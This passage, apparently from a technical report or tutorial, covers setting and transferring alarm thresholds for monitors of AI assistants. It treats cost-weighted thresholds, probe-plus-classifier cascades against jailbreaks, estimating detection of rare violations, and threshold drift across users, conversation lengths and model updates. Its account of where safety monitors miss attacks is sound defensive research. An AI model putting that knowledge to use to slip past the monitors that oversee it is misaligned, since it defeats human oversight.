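Lowering the threshold slightly adds alarms in conversations that score just below it. Suppose a share $p$ of those conversations contain a violation. The extra alarms save $pC_M$ per conversation and cost $(1-p)C_F$. They are worth having as long as the saving is larger, which means as long as $p$ exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

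The best threshold is the score at which $p=p^*$. With $g_1$ and $g_0$ for the probability densities of the score in conversations with and without a violation, Bayes' rule turns this into

$$\frac{g_1(\theta)}{g_0(\theta)}=\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

A lower base rate makes the right-hand side larger, so an alarm should require stronger evidence. The right-hand side is smaller when a missed violation does more harm. The rule assumes that higher scores always make a violation more likely.

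Suppose a wrongly promised refund costs the shop $300, and 1 conversation in 1,000 contains such a promise. Each conversation's highest score follows a normal distribution with a spread of 1, and its mean is 3.17 higher in conversations with a violation. A threshold of 2.33 would then give the familiar 80% detection and 1% false alarms. The best threshold depends on the response. All the costs in this table are invented:

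| Response to an alarm | $C_F$ | $C_M$ | $p^*$ | False alarms | Detection | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remind the model of the rule, which works half the time | $0.05 | $150 | 0.03% | 11% | 97% | 0.9% |
| have a person review the reply | $2 | $300 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 84% | 5.5% |
| end the conversation | $30 | $300 | 9.1% | 0.12% | 55% | 32% |

When an alarm triggers a reminder, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct at the best threshold, but raising the threshold would cost the shop more. When an alarm ends the conversation, the best threshold produces far fewer false alarms but misses almost half of the violations. In every row, precision is higher than $p^*$ because $p^*$ applies only to the least suspicious conversations that still raise an alarm.

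If the base rate of violations falls to 1 in 10,000, the best threshold for human review has a false alarm rate of only 0.18% and catches 60% of violations instead of 84%. So rarer violations lower the detection rate as well as precision, unless the operator accepts a higher cost.

The calculation treats the loss from a false alarm as fixed, which Axelsson's fourth premise calls into question. A reviewer who has read a hundred false alarms may dismiss the next correct one. If tired reviewers overlook half of the correct alarms, alarms prevent half as much loss on average, and the best threshold is higher. An operator can test for this by mixing known violations into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

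*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error on validation data, counting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the miss rate. They chose this weighting, they explain, because real attacks are very rare.

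In the cost formula, a weight of ten stands for $(1-\beta)C_F/(\beta C_M)$, so if 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, it would imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm. On test data, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. At that attack rate, its precision would be 1.3%, which could be fine for selecting requests for a closer look but would be poor for blocking them.

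### A cheap signal first, a stronger check second

A second check can remove most false alarms before they reach a person or a customer. An internal signal works well as the first check because the model already computes its hidden states, and a probe that reads them adds almost no computation.

Suppose the same million conversations, 1,000 of which contain violations, go through two stages. The first uses a loose threshold that catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of benign conversations. It sends 900 violations and 49,950 benign conversations, about 5% of the total, to a stronger check, such as a large language model that reads the whole transcript. On ordinary traffic, the stronger check also catches 90% of violations but flags only 1% of benign conversations. If the two stages' errors are independent, the result is 810 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, a precision of 62%.

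Independence is a lot to ask. A customer who argues at length about refunds, without receiving a promise, may raise the probe's score and also confuse the model that reads the transcript. The two stages may have learned from the same labelled examples, including the same wrong labels. The stronger check will then do worse on the benign conversations it receives than on ordinary ones:

| Benign conversations from the first stage that the second also flags | False alarms | Precision |
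|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 500 | 62% |
| 5% | 2,498 | 24% |
| 20% (the most possible) | 9,990 | 7.5% |

In the last row, the first stage also flags every benign conversation that the stronger check would wrongly flag, so it saves computation but removes no false alarms. An operator should therefore measure the second stage's false-alarm rate on conversations that the first stage has selected. The table keeps detection at 81%, but overlap between the stages on real violations would raise it, because the violations that reach the second stage would be easy for it to detect.

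*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic, built to stop users from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores each exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

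In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated cases. The system used about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier one that ran a large classifier on every exchange, though a newer model and a more efficient pipeline account for part of the reduction. The 0.05% includes both correct and false alarms, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%, but the figure isn't a base rate for violations.

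Cunningham and colleagues also measured how similarly the stages rank jailbreak attempts by human testers. The rank correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between two classifiers of different sizes. They conclude that the probe picks up complementary signals, which would explain why averaging it with the classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. But this comparison used attack attempts, so it provides little evidence about whether the stages raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges, and precision depends mostly on those false alarms. The stages in the final system also can't be independent, because the probe's score makes up more than half of the final score.

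Kramár and colleagues combine the stages differently, using two thresholds. Their system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. When it sent on about 8% of cases, its weighted error was lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. The upper threshold needs particular care when violations are rare, because nothing checks the alarms above it.

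The second stage of a monitor cannot recover conversations that the first stage discards. In the Claude.ai study, a small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical work. Sharma and colleagues found that it kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe rating, so the study would have missed the rest.

### Estimating detection when violations are rare

Precision is fairly easy to measure in use, because a reviewer only has to read alarms. At a true precision of 7.4%, reading 400 randomly chosen alarms gives an estimate within about 2.6 percentage points. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the missed violations are among the conversations that raised no alarm.

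A random sample of 10,000 conversations contains about ten violations at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. If the monitor catches eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. Estimating a detection rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points requires about 250 violations, and finding that many means labelling about 250,000 conversations. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it means labelling 2.5 million.

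Seeing even one violation may take a large sample. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one event when the true rate is 0.003%. OpenAI says its deployment simulations, which use a new model to regenerate replies to real prompts, can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Sampling suspicious conversations at a higher rate reduces the labelling work. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of stratified sampling for very rare failures, with a correction for the resulting bias. In the example with a million conversations, 989,210 raise no alarm, and 200 of those contain a violation. Suppose 140 of the 200 are among the highest-scoring 5% of conversations without an alarm, just below the threshold. A reviewer who labels 5,000 conversations from that 5%, about a tenth of them, finds about 14 violations. Multiplying by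 10 gives an estimate of about 140.

The remaining 60 violations are hard to estimate. Labeling another 5,000 conversations from the other 95% will usually find none of them, and each one found counts as 188 in the estimate. The estimated detection rate is 800/940, or 85%, if the sample contains none, and falls to 800/1,128, or 71%, if it contains one. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from violations that the monitor scores as ordinary, and more labels near the threshold don't reduce it.

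Most studies avoid the problem by testing on sets enriched with violations. If half of 500 test conversations contain a violation, the measured detection rate is accurate to about 5 percentage points with very little labelling. Such a set is also useful for comparing two monitors on the same cases and finding the kinds of violation that a monitor misses.

Precision measured on a test set enriched with attacks does not predict precision in use. *SafeDream* caught 88.7% of the attacks in XGuard-Train and raised false alarms on 7.9% of the benign conversations. The set had one benign conversation for every attack, so 92% of the alarms were correct. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack and both rates stayed the same, only 1.1% of the alarms would be correct.

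An enriched set can also give the wrong idea of which failures are common. Williams and colleagues compared real traffic with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For GPT-5.4, the results included:

| Category | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Violations per 100,000 turns of real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | 21.0% | 63 |
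| violence | 16.9% | 14 |
| sexual content | 6.7% | 110 |
| non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11 |

The model failed on violence two and a half times as often as on sexual content in the test, but only an eighth as often in real traffic. Across three model releases, there were 13 cases in which a category's frequency changed sizeably. Predictions from the test set about whether the category would become more or less common were correct in 7 of them, which is about chance. Predictions based on replies regenerated from a random sample of real prompts were correct in 12.

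An enriched set measures the detection rate better than any other figure, but only for violations like those in the set. A set built from an earlier monitor's alarms leaves out whatever that monitor missed. Attacks written by testers have little in common with an assistant's promise to refund a grieving customer. To measure detection of such promises, the shop could stage conversations in which customers ask for refunds in many ordinary ways, label the replies, and check how many of the resulting promises the monitor catches. The false-alarm rate and the base rate would still have to come from a random sample of real conversations.

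## Using a threshold on different users and applications

The furniture shop sets its threshold on conversations with its own customers. If the shop opens in another country or licenses the assistant to a different kind of business, it will want to keep that threshold. Calibration transfer is how well a threshold keeps its intended false-alarm rate on data it was not set on. This is easiest to study while the model stays the same, because a new model also changes the statistic.

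### What has to carry over

Let $s(x)$ be the score of a case $x$, such as a prompt or a conversation. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, define the threshold for a target rate $\alpha$ as

$$\tau_\alpha(C)=Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{s(x):x\in C\}\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the calibration set and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceed. On benign data from elsewhere, the false-alarm rate is the share of cases that score above $\tau_\alpha(C)$. It stays at $\alpha$ only if the upper tail of benign scores is the same in both places. Equal averages are not enough.

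A good AUROC requires less. Positive cases in the new application only have to score higher than benign cases from that application. If every score there is higher by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but more benign cases cross the threshold. For normally distributed benign scores, the false-alarm rates change as follows:

| Intended rate | Benign mean half a spread higher | One spread higher | Same mean, spread 1.5 times as large |
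|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 26% | 14% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

When the signal shifts toward the threshold, the false alarm rate grows by a larger factor if the threshold is strict. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a 5% false alarm rate by five and a 0.1% rate by eighteen. This is a problem for anyone who needs very few false alarms because violations are rare. A shift away from the threshold usually makes the monitor miss more violations, even though it reduces false alarms.

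The operator can compute the AUROC on the new application's data alone to find out whether the ranking has failed or only the threshold. If only the threshold has failed, the operator can reset it with benign conversations from the new application. If the ranking has failed, no threshold will restore the old performance, and the detector needs new training data or a different signal.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, give an example in which the ranking carried over better than the threshold. They projected the hidden states of a small Llama model onto a direction that separates acceptable texts from violations. They built the direction from ten collections of texts about regulation or safety, tested it on an eleventh, and repeated this for each collection. The average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.85 when the direction came from the same collection.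 A model that only counted words also averaged 0.73. But with one fixed threshold across domains, meant to catch 95% of cases, the false-alarm rate rose to between 77% and 94%. The ranking also failed when they left out all the safety collections or all the regulatory ones, with AUROC on the missing kind falling to about chance.

Resetting the threshold can greatly improve a detector's classifications if the detector already ranks cases well. Sadhu and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard, a text-based safety classifier, on regulatory cases. Its AUROC was 0.91, but its F1 at the built-in threshold was only 0.16. Choosing a new threshold using ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.80.

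*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a case in which a new threshold could not restore accuracy. Five probes on hidden states had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on data like their training data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on a set of closely matched harmful and harmless requests. At the old threshold, each probe flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more of the harmful requests.

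### From curated prompts to real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the most direct test of calibration transfer for internal signals. They tested four detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of jailbreak prompts. MTK, the detector they studied most closely, compares a prompt's hidden states at each layer with those of 1,600 benign and malicious examples. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect checks the hidden states for refusal-related patterns, and the fourth detector is a linear probe. The baseline was a perplexity detector, which uses neither hidden states nor gradients.

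Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%. On 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, a second set of real prompts, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

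The results for Llama-2 show what this did to detection. The last two columns use thresholds reset on real users' prompts:

| Detector | Benign ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, reset to 5% | Attacks caught, reset to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
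| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The small size of the calibration set, 200 prompts, doesn't explain the gap. With a set that small, chance alone could produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The two rates of 7.8% are within that range, but most of the other combinations have higher rates. Tehabsim and colleagues also calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, and its false-alarm rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold.

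A threshold set on one kind of prompt can be wrong for another. MTK and the linear probe gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so the threshold set on Dolly was too low for real users. Dolly had also supplied 300 of the 800 benign examples behind these two detectors. No prompt appeared in both the examples and the calibration set, but the detectors had already learned that prompts of this kind are benign. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity detector learned from no such examples and its false alarm rate also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat for all four models. Unnoticed attacks among the real prompts are not a good explanation, because removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

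Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but much of the earlier detection had depended on a loose threshold. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 for one family of attacks, which add an optimised suffix to a harmful request, but caught only 11% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At 7.6% it would have caught all of them, because their scores lay close together just below the threshold. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families, although average AUROCs reached 0.96.

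Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat transferred to the other real-user collection better than thresholds set on the curated Dolly prompts did, though the transfer was not exact. An operator who has no traffic yet should therefore prefer other people's real prompts to curated ones when setting a threshold.

All of these were single prompts. In a 20-turn conversation with independent turns, flagging 1% of benign turns instead of the intended 0.25% would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to 18%.

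Changes much smaller than a move to new users can also make a threshold unreliable. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector that flags an AI agent's email reply if its text is too similar to earlier messages. The threshold flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies used for calibration, but it flagged 15 of 192 new replies by one model and 69 of 192 by another. The four kinds of task were the same, and only the wording of the requests and the format of the source messages had changed. The calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If the templates are the independent units, zero false alarms on 24 of them shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 12%, at 95% confidence. The first model's 8% is within that limit, but the second model's 36% is far above it. Gao's AgentDojo threshold flagged 18.7% of benign tasks instead of 10% after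 a similar change of tasks.

### From synthetic conversations to real ones

Kulkarni observed a much larger failure with a detector that reads hidden states over several turns and was trained on 1,125 conversations written by a language model. On new synthetic conversations, the version for Gemma 3 27B caught 93.8% of attacks with 3.5% false alarms. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of real conversations, detectors trained only on synthetic data flagged 99.1% of benign conversations.

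Kulkarni then added 1,200 real conversations and 300 attacks from SafeDialBench to the training data. On a test set that mixed all three sources, Qwen 2.5 32B, the best of four models, reached 89.4% detection with 2.4% false alarms. Gemma reached 85.3% detection with 4.0% false alarms.

The threshold was 0.5 throughout, so the 99.1% alone doesn't show whether the detector had stopped scoring attacks above benign conversations. If benign real conversations had all scored about 0.8 and attacks about 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 would have separated them. But Kulkarni also plotted the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds, and on real conversations the curve was substantially worse for the detector trained only on synthetic data than for the retrained version. At least part of the failure was therefore in the classifier, and no new threshold could have made it match the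 retrained version. Kulkarni didn't try changing only the threshold, so how much that would have helped is unknown.

The combined result also depends heavily on the composition of the test set. For Qwen, the results by source were:

| Source | Attacks | Caught | Benign conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 597 | 95.5% | 200 | 2.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 166 | 55.3% | 634 | 5.4% |
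| SafeDialBench | 200 | 100% | 0 | – |
| Reported for all three | 963 | 89.4% | 834 | 2.4% |

Only about one attack in six came from real users, and the detector missed nearly half of those. The false-alarm figures are inconsistent, since 2.0% of 200 and 5.4% of 634 would give about 4.6% overall. An operator with real users should expect results closer to the second row than the last.

Tests that left out one source at a time show how specific the training was. The detector flagged every LMSYS conversation, benign or not, when its training data included no real conversations, and it caught none of the SafeDialBench attacks when SafeDialBench was left out. Flagging everything or nothing doesn't show how well the detector ranks conversations, so these results don't separate the two kinds of failure either.

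A text-based monitor gives a clearer example of a threshold failing even though the monitor still usually ranks attacks above benign conversations. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) trained a small neural network on synthetic eight-turn conversations. The network tracks changes of topic, the information disclosed so far and the model's refusals. They then tested it on three-turn conversations, using 750 attacks written by people and 222 benign conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. The AUROC was 0.92, but at the old threshold the monitor caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with 1.8% false alarms. A new threshold could have raised detection to 90%, with 16% false alarms.

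Mishra and colleagues also measured false alarms on samples of 120 and 1,000 benign ShareGPT conversations. The result depended almost entirely on where the threshold came from:

| Score | Threshold | Data used to set it | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of signals | 0.018 | CoSafe, a collection of attacks | 100% of 120 |
| Weighted sum of signals | 0.643 | synthetic, three kinds of attack | 0% of 1,000 |
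| Neural network | 0.643 | synthetic, three kinds of attack | 20% of 1,000 |
| Network trained to ignore the kind of attack | 0.476 | synthetic, five kinds of attack | 100% of 1,000 |
| Network trained to ignore the kind of attack | 0.492 | the same ShareGPT conversations | 0% of 1,000 |

The first threshold was set to catch 90% of the three-turn attacks in CoSafe, some of which scored very low. It caused no false alarms within CoSafe, because the negative cases there have only one turn and score close to zero. Harmless conversations with several turns score higher, and all 120 of them exceeded the threshold.

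In the last two rows, raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 removed every false alarm, so all 1,000 benign scores must have fallen between those values. A slight shift in scores would bring the false alarms back. Mishra and colleagues also chose the second threshold using the same conversations on which they measured the 0% false-alarm rate, so that rate is not an independent test. They report 90% detection at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, but these figures can't both describe the same attacks, because raising the threshold can't increase detection. The test shows how badly a borrowed threshold can fail, but it is weak evidence that 0.492 would work in use.

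### Longer inputs and more turns

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes on short prompts only. They then applied them unchanged to prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with computer code. What happened depended on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

| How the probe combines tokens | Benign flagged: short | Benign flagged: long | Attacks missed: short | Attacks missed: long |
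|---|---|---|---|---|
| average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% |
| highest value of a running average | 1.0% | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| highest token for each of 20 heads | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| highest average in any ten-token window (the selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful request, so the probe almost never raises an alarm. Taking the maximum raises too many false alarms on long prompts, because each additional token is another chance of a high score. A conversation's highest turn score rises with its length for the same reason. The selected probe takes the highest weighted average in a short window, with weights that depend on the content, and its error rates stayed low on long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it required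 22 times the resources.

Kramár and colleagues found that their selected probe made more errors on multi-turn conversations than on short requests. Among harmless cybersecurity requests, which are easy to confuse with attacks, it flagged 6.7% of the short ones and 11.5% of the multi-turn ones. Its miss rate on attacks rose from 9% to 26%. The running-average probe flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations and missed 5% of the attacks, while the plain-average probe flagged 8% and missed 63%. These two probes might rank conversations similarly but have thresholds in different places, and one pair of error rates per probe isn't enough to tell. The false-alarm figures also seem to come from only 61 synthetic conversations, and the training data contained 41 multi-turn attacks.

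False-alarm rates can be lower in longer conversations. Kulkarni's detectors had false-alarm rates of 4.6% to 5.7% on real conversations of up to ten turns, and 0% to 2.9% on those with more than 20 turns. Detection also fell, from 53–58% to 31–42%. Kulkarni suggests that long benign conversations accumulate so much movement in the hidden states that attacks stand out less. Whether length raises or lowers the false-alarm rate therefore depends on the detector, and an operator has to measure the effect.

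### From support chats to tutoring sessions

Suppose the company that built the furniture shop's assistant also runs a tutoring service on the same model. The tutoring prompt is 300 tokens long, like the shop's, and includes the rule that the tutor must never give a full solution before the student has tried the problem. A tutoring session lasts 60 turns of 300 tokens each, while a support chat lasts 20 turns of 150 tokens. The company has a threshold for support chats and wants to use it for both services.

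If the statistic is the share of attention on the system prompt, the benign mean for each turn number no longer applies. With evenly spread attention, the expected shares are:

| Turn | Support chat | Tutoring session | Difference in benign spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.167 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.091 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 4.3 |
| 60 | no data | 0.016 | – |

With the shop's baseline, nearly every harmless tutoring turn would raise an alarm. The company can correct this part without any tutoring data by subtracting the expected share $P/(P+n)$ for the actual number of tokens $n$. The correction also gives an expected value for turns 21 to 60, which no support chat reaches.

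The spread around that expected value has to come from real sessions, as does the typical level of a statistic that depends on the topic, such as the projection on the Assistant Axis. An algebra session may stay close to the assistant end, but a student upset about failing an exam could move the projection as much as the customer who talked about her father.

Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm, even if the per-turn rate stays the same. At a rate of 0.25% per turn, the chance of at least one false alarm over 60 independent turns is 13.9%. For a CUSUM with an average run length of 400 turns, the upper limit on this chance rises from 5% for a 20-turn conversation to 15% for a 60-turn one. Lasting differences between people also matter more in longer conversations. If a student's readings are consistently half a standard deviation above the baseline, a CUSUM with $k=0.5$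 and $h=4$ triggers a false alarm after 27 turns on average. Most support chats end before that point, but it is less than halfway through a 60-turn tutoring session.

The violation is different too. Mishra and colleagues describe a student who starts by asking for hints, then asks for increasingly specific help until they have the full answer. Each request seems reasonable by itself. The researchers didn't test their monitor on tutoring logs, so even if the false-alarm rate carried over, the company would need labelled tutoring sessions to measure the detection rate and a new base rate to calculate precision.

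### One threshold or several

After these corrections, the company can pool the benign conversations from both services and set one threshold, or set a separate threshold for each. Suppose each service has 40 benign conversations, and the company wants a 5% false-alarm rate per conversation.

A pooled threshold controls only the overall rate. If the highest scores in each service are normally distributed with the same spread but different means, the two rates move apart:

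| Difference between the means, in spreads | Rate in the lower-scoring service | Rate in the higher-scoring service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 9.9% |

The higher rate can't exceed 10% here, because each service supplies half of the data. If tutoring supplied only a tenth of the data, up to half of its harmless sessions could raise an alarm with the overall rate still at 5%. Pooling is therefore both riskiest and most tempting for a new application with little data.

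A separate threshold gives the right alarm rate on average, but the rate varies widely by chance when the calibration set is small. With 40 conversations, the rank rule for the average sets the threshold at the second-highest of the 40 conversation maximums. The actual alarm rate is then above 9.4% for one calibration set in ten and below 1.3% for another one in ten. This error is about as large as the error from pooling services whose means differ by slightly less than half a spread, so pooling is better if the services are more alike than that. With 400 conversations from each service, a separate threshold's alarm rate is typically off by about one percentage point, so even a small difference between the services justifies separate thresholds.

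Setting a separate threshold for a group also requires a minimum number of conversations. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains, for the equivalent problem in classification, that a group with fewer than $1/\alpha-1$ cases has no finite threshold of its own. If $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate, the minimum is 19 conversations for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. Guaranteeing those targets with 95% confidence requires 59 and 299 conversations, respectively.

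There are compromises for small groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) moves each group's threshold towards the pooled one, and moves it further when the group is small. One way to do this for a group with $n$ conversations is

$$\theta=w\,\theta_{\text{group}}+(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{pooled}},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ determines how much data a group needs before its own threshold dominates. With a pooled threshold of 3.0, a tutoring threshold of 3.6 and $\lambda=40$, the company would use 3.2 after 20 tutoring sessions and 3.5 after 200. The result no longer has the exact guarantee of the rank rule in either service.

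A company with fifty client businesses could instead group those with similar scores, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) proposes. The method uses part of the calibration data to form the groups and the rest to set a threshold for each group. *pintervals* (2026), which describes a software package that includes this method, notes that the error for each member is small when the score distributions within its group are similar. With only two services, grouping just means pooling them or keeping them separate.

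The company can check whether one threshold suits all its clients by using a method from *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-based detector. *Gate AI* recalculates the threshold for each data source at the same false-alarm rate and reports how much the thresholds vary. Thresholds calculated from small samples vary even when the sources are identical, so the company should compare the variation between its clients with the variation it gets after assigning conversations to clients at random.

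A separate threshold for each conversation length is hard to apply because at turn 8 nobody knows whether the conversation will last 10 turns or 60. The threshold can depend on the turn number instead. For instance, the company could allow 3% false alarms in turns 1 to 20 and 2% in turns 21 to 60, and set each threshold using the highest scores within that range. If both thresholds meet their targets, the total can't exceed 5%. But the second threshold requires at least 49 benign sessions that go past turn 20, or 149 for 95% confidence, and none of these can come from the support chats.

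With 40 conversations from each service, the company would do best to start with one threshold on the corrected scores and run the monitor on tutoring sessions without acting on its alarms. It could then check 100 harmless sessions. If the true false alarm rate is 5%, it should expect about five false alarms and would see ten or more less than 3% of the time, so ten or more would be a good reason to set a separate threshold. Fewer than ten would be less informative, because a true rate of 15% would produce ten or more about 94% of the time, but a rate of 10% would do so only 55% of the time.

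## Keeping or resetting a threshold when the model changes

When the furniture shop's assistant moves to a new model version, the customers write what they wrote last week, but the same words produce different hidden states. Take a probe with the raw score $w\cdot h+b$. If the update changes the hidden state for some text from $h$ to $h+d$ and the operator keeps the old probe, the new score is

$$w\cdot(h+d)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+w\cdot d.$$

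Ordinary training doesn't keep $w\cdot d$ at zero, because developers train a model on its outputs, regardless of how this moves its internal states. Attention shares and distances need no learned direction, but they also depend on the weights, so an update can change them too.

### The same ranking with more false alarms

If $w\cdot d$ is the same for every text, all scores shift by the same amount. In the ten invented conversations used earlier to illustrate operating points, a threshold of 0.50 flagged one of the six benign ones. Adding 0.05 to every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. But benign conversation E rises from 0.48 to 0.53 and crosses the threshold, which increases the false-alarm rate from one in six to two in six.

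For normally distributed scores and a 1% threshold, a shift of 0.27 spreads is enough to double the rate.

### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from a model's hidden states, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the model's successor. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, testing two of the updates again on a second dataset. Each comparison used five probes and 1,000 splits of the benign prompts into calibration and test sets. They counted an update as damaging if the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell to half or less.

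Eleven of the 18 comparisons showed damage. The table gives eight of the 18, including the extremes:

| Phase | Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Detection, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| 1 | Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
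| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| 2 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

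(A base model only continues text, and an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions.)

The largest increase in the false-alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is higher than those two figures imply because it is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. In the last row, the monitor almost stopped raising false alarms but lost half of its detections. No AUROC in the 18 comparisons changed by more than 0.0058, so an operator who checked only the AUROC would have noticed neither failure.

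In Phase 1, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In Phase 2, it doubled in two of nine and fell sharply in one. Phase 1 started from base models and gave them the bare prompt, while Phase 2 mostly compared instruct models and used their chat formats. Both the kind of update and the input format therefore differed between the phases, and Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results to either. The larger of the two Phase 2 increases came from that phase's only base model, but its input format changed as well. An anonymous study they cite, on two other model families, also found that updates to an already fine-tuned model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model. That is mildly reassuring for the furniture shop, which would normally replace one instruct model with another.

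Where the monitor reads the hidden state also matters. The Phase 2 figures above average over the user's words. When Shire and Kim used the last token of the formatted prompt instead, no update doubled the false-alarm rate, but three cut it by half or more. They also chose the layer again, so position may not fully explain the difference. Several of the per-turn statistics described earlier use a last token, and for those an update may be more likely to cause too few alarms than too many.

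A small amount of fine-tuning can make an existing threshold as unreliable as a new release can. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate for one Mistral model was 21 times its target at the worst layer, compared with 1.6 times after the same number of steps on general instructions. Each figure comes from a single training run. The average false-alarm rate can also look stable while the rate for one type of prompt rises sharply. From Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms rose by only 17% on ordinary benign prompts but more than doubled on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

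All of these tests used single prompts. Four of the ten rises were also close enough to a factor of two that a different split of the prompts could have put them below it.

### What an AUROC check misses

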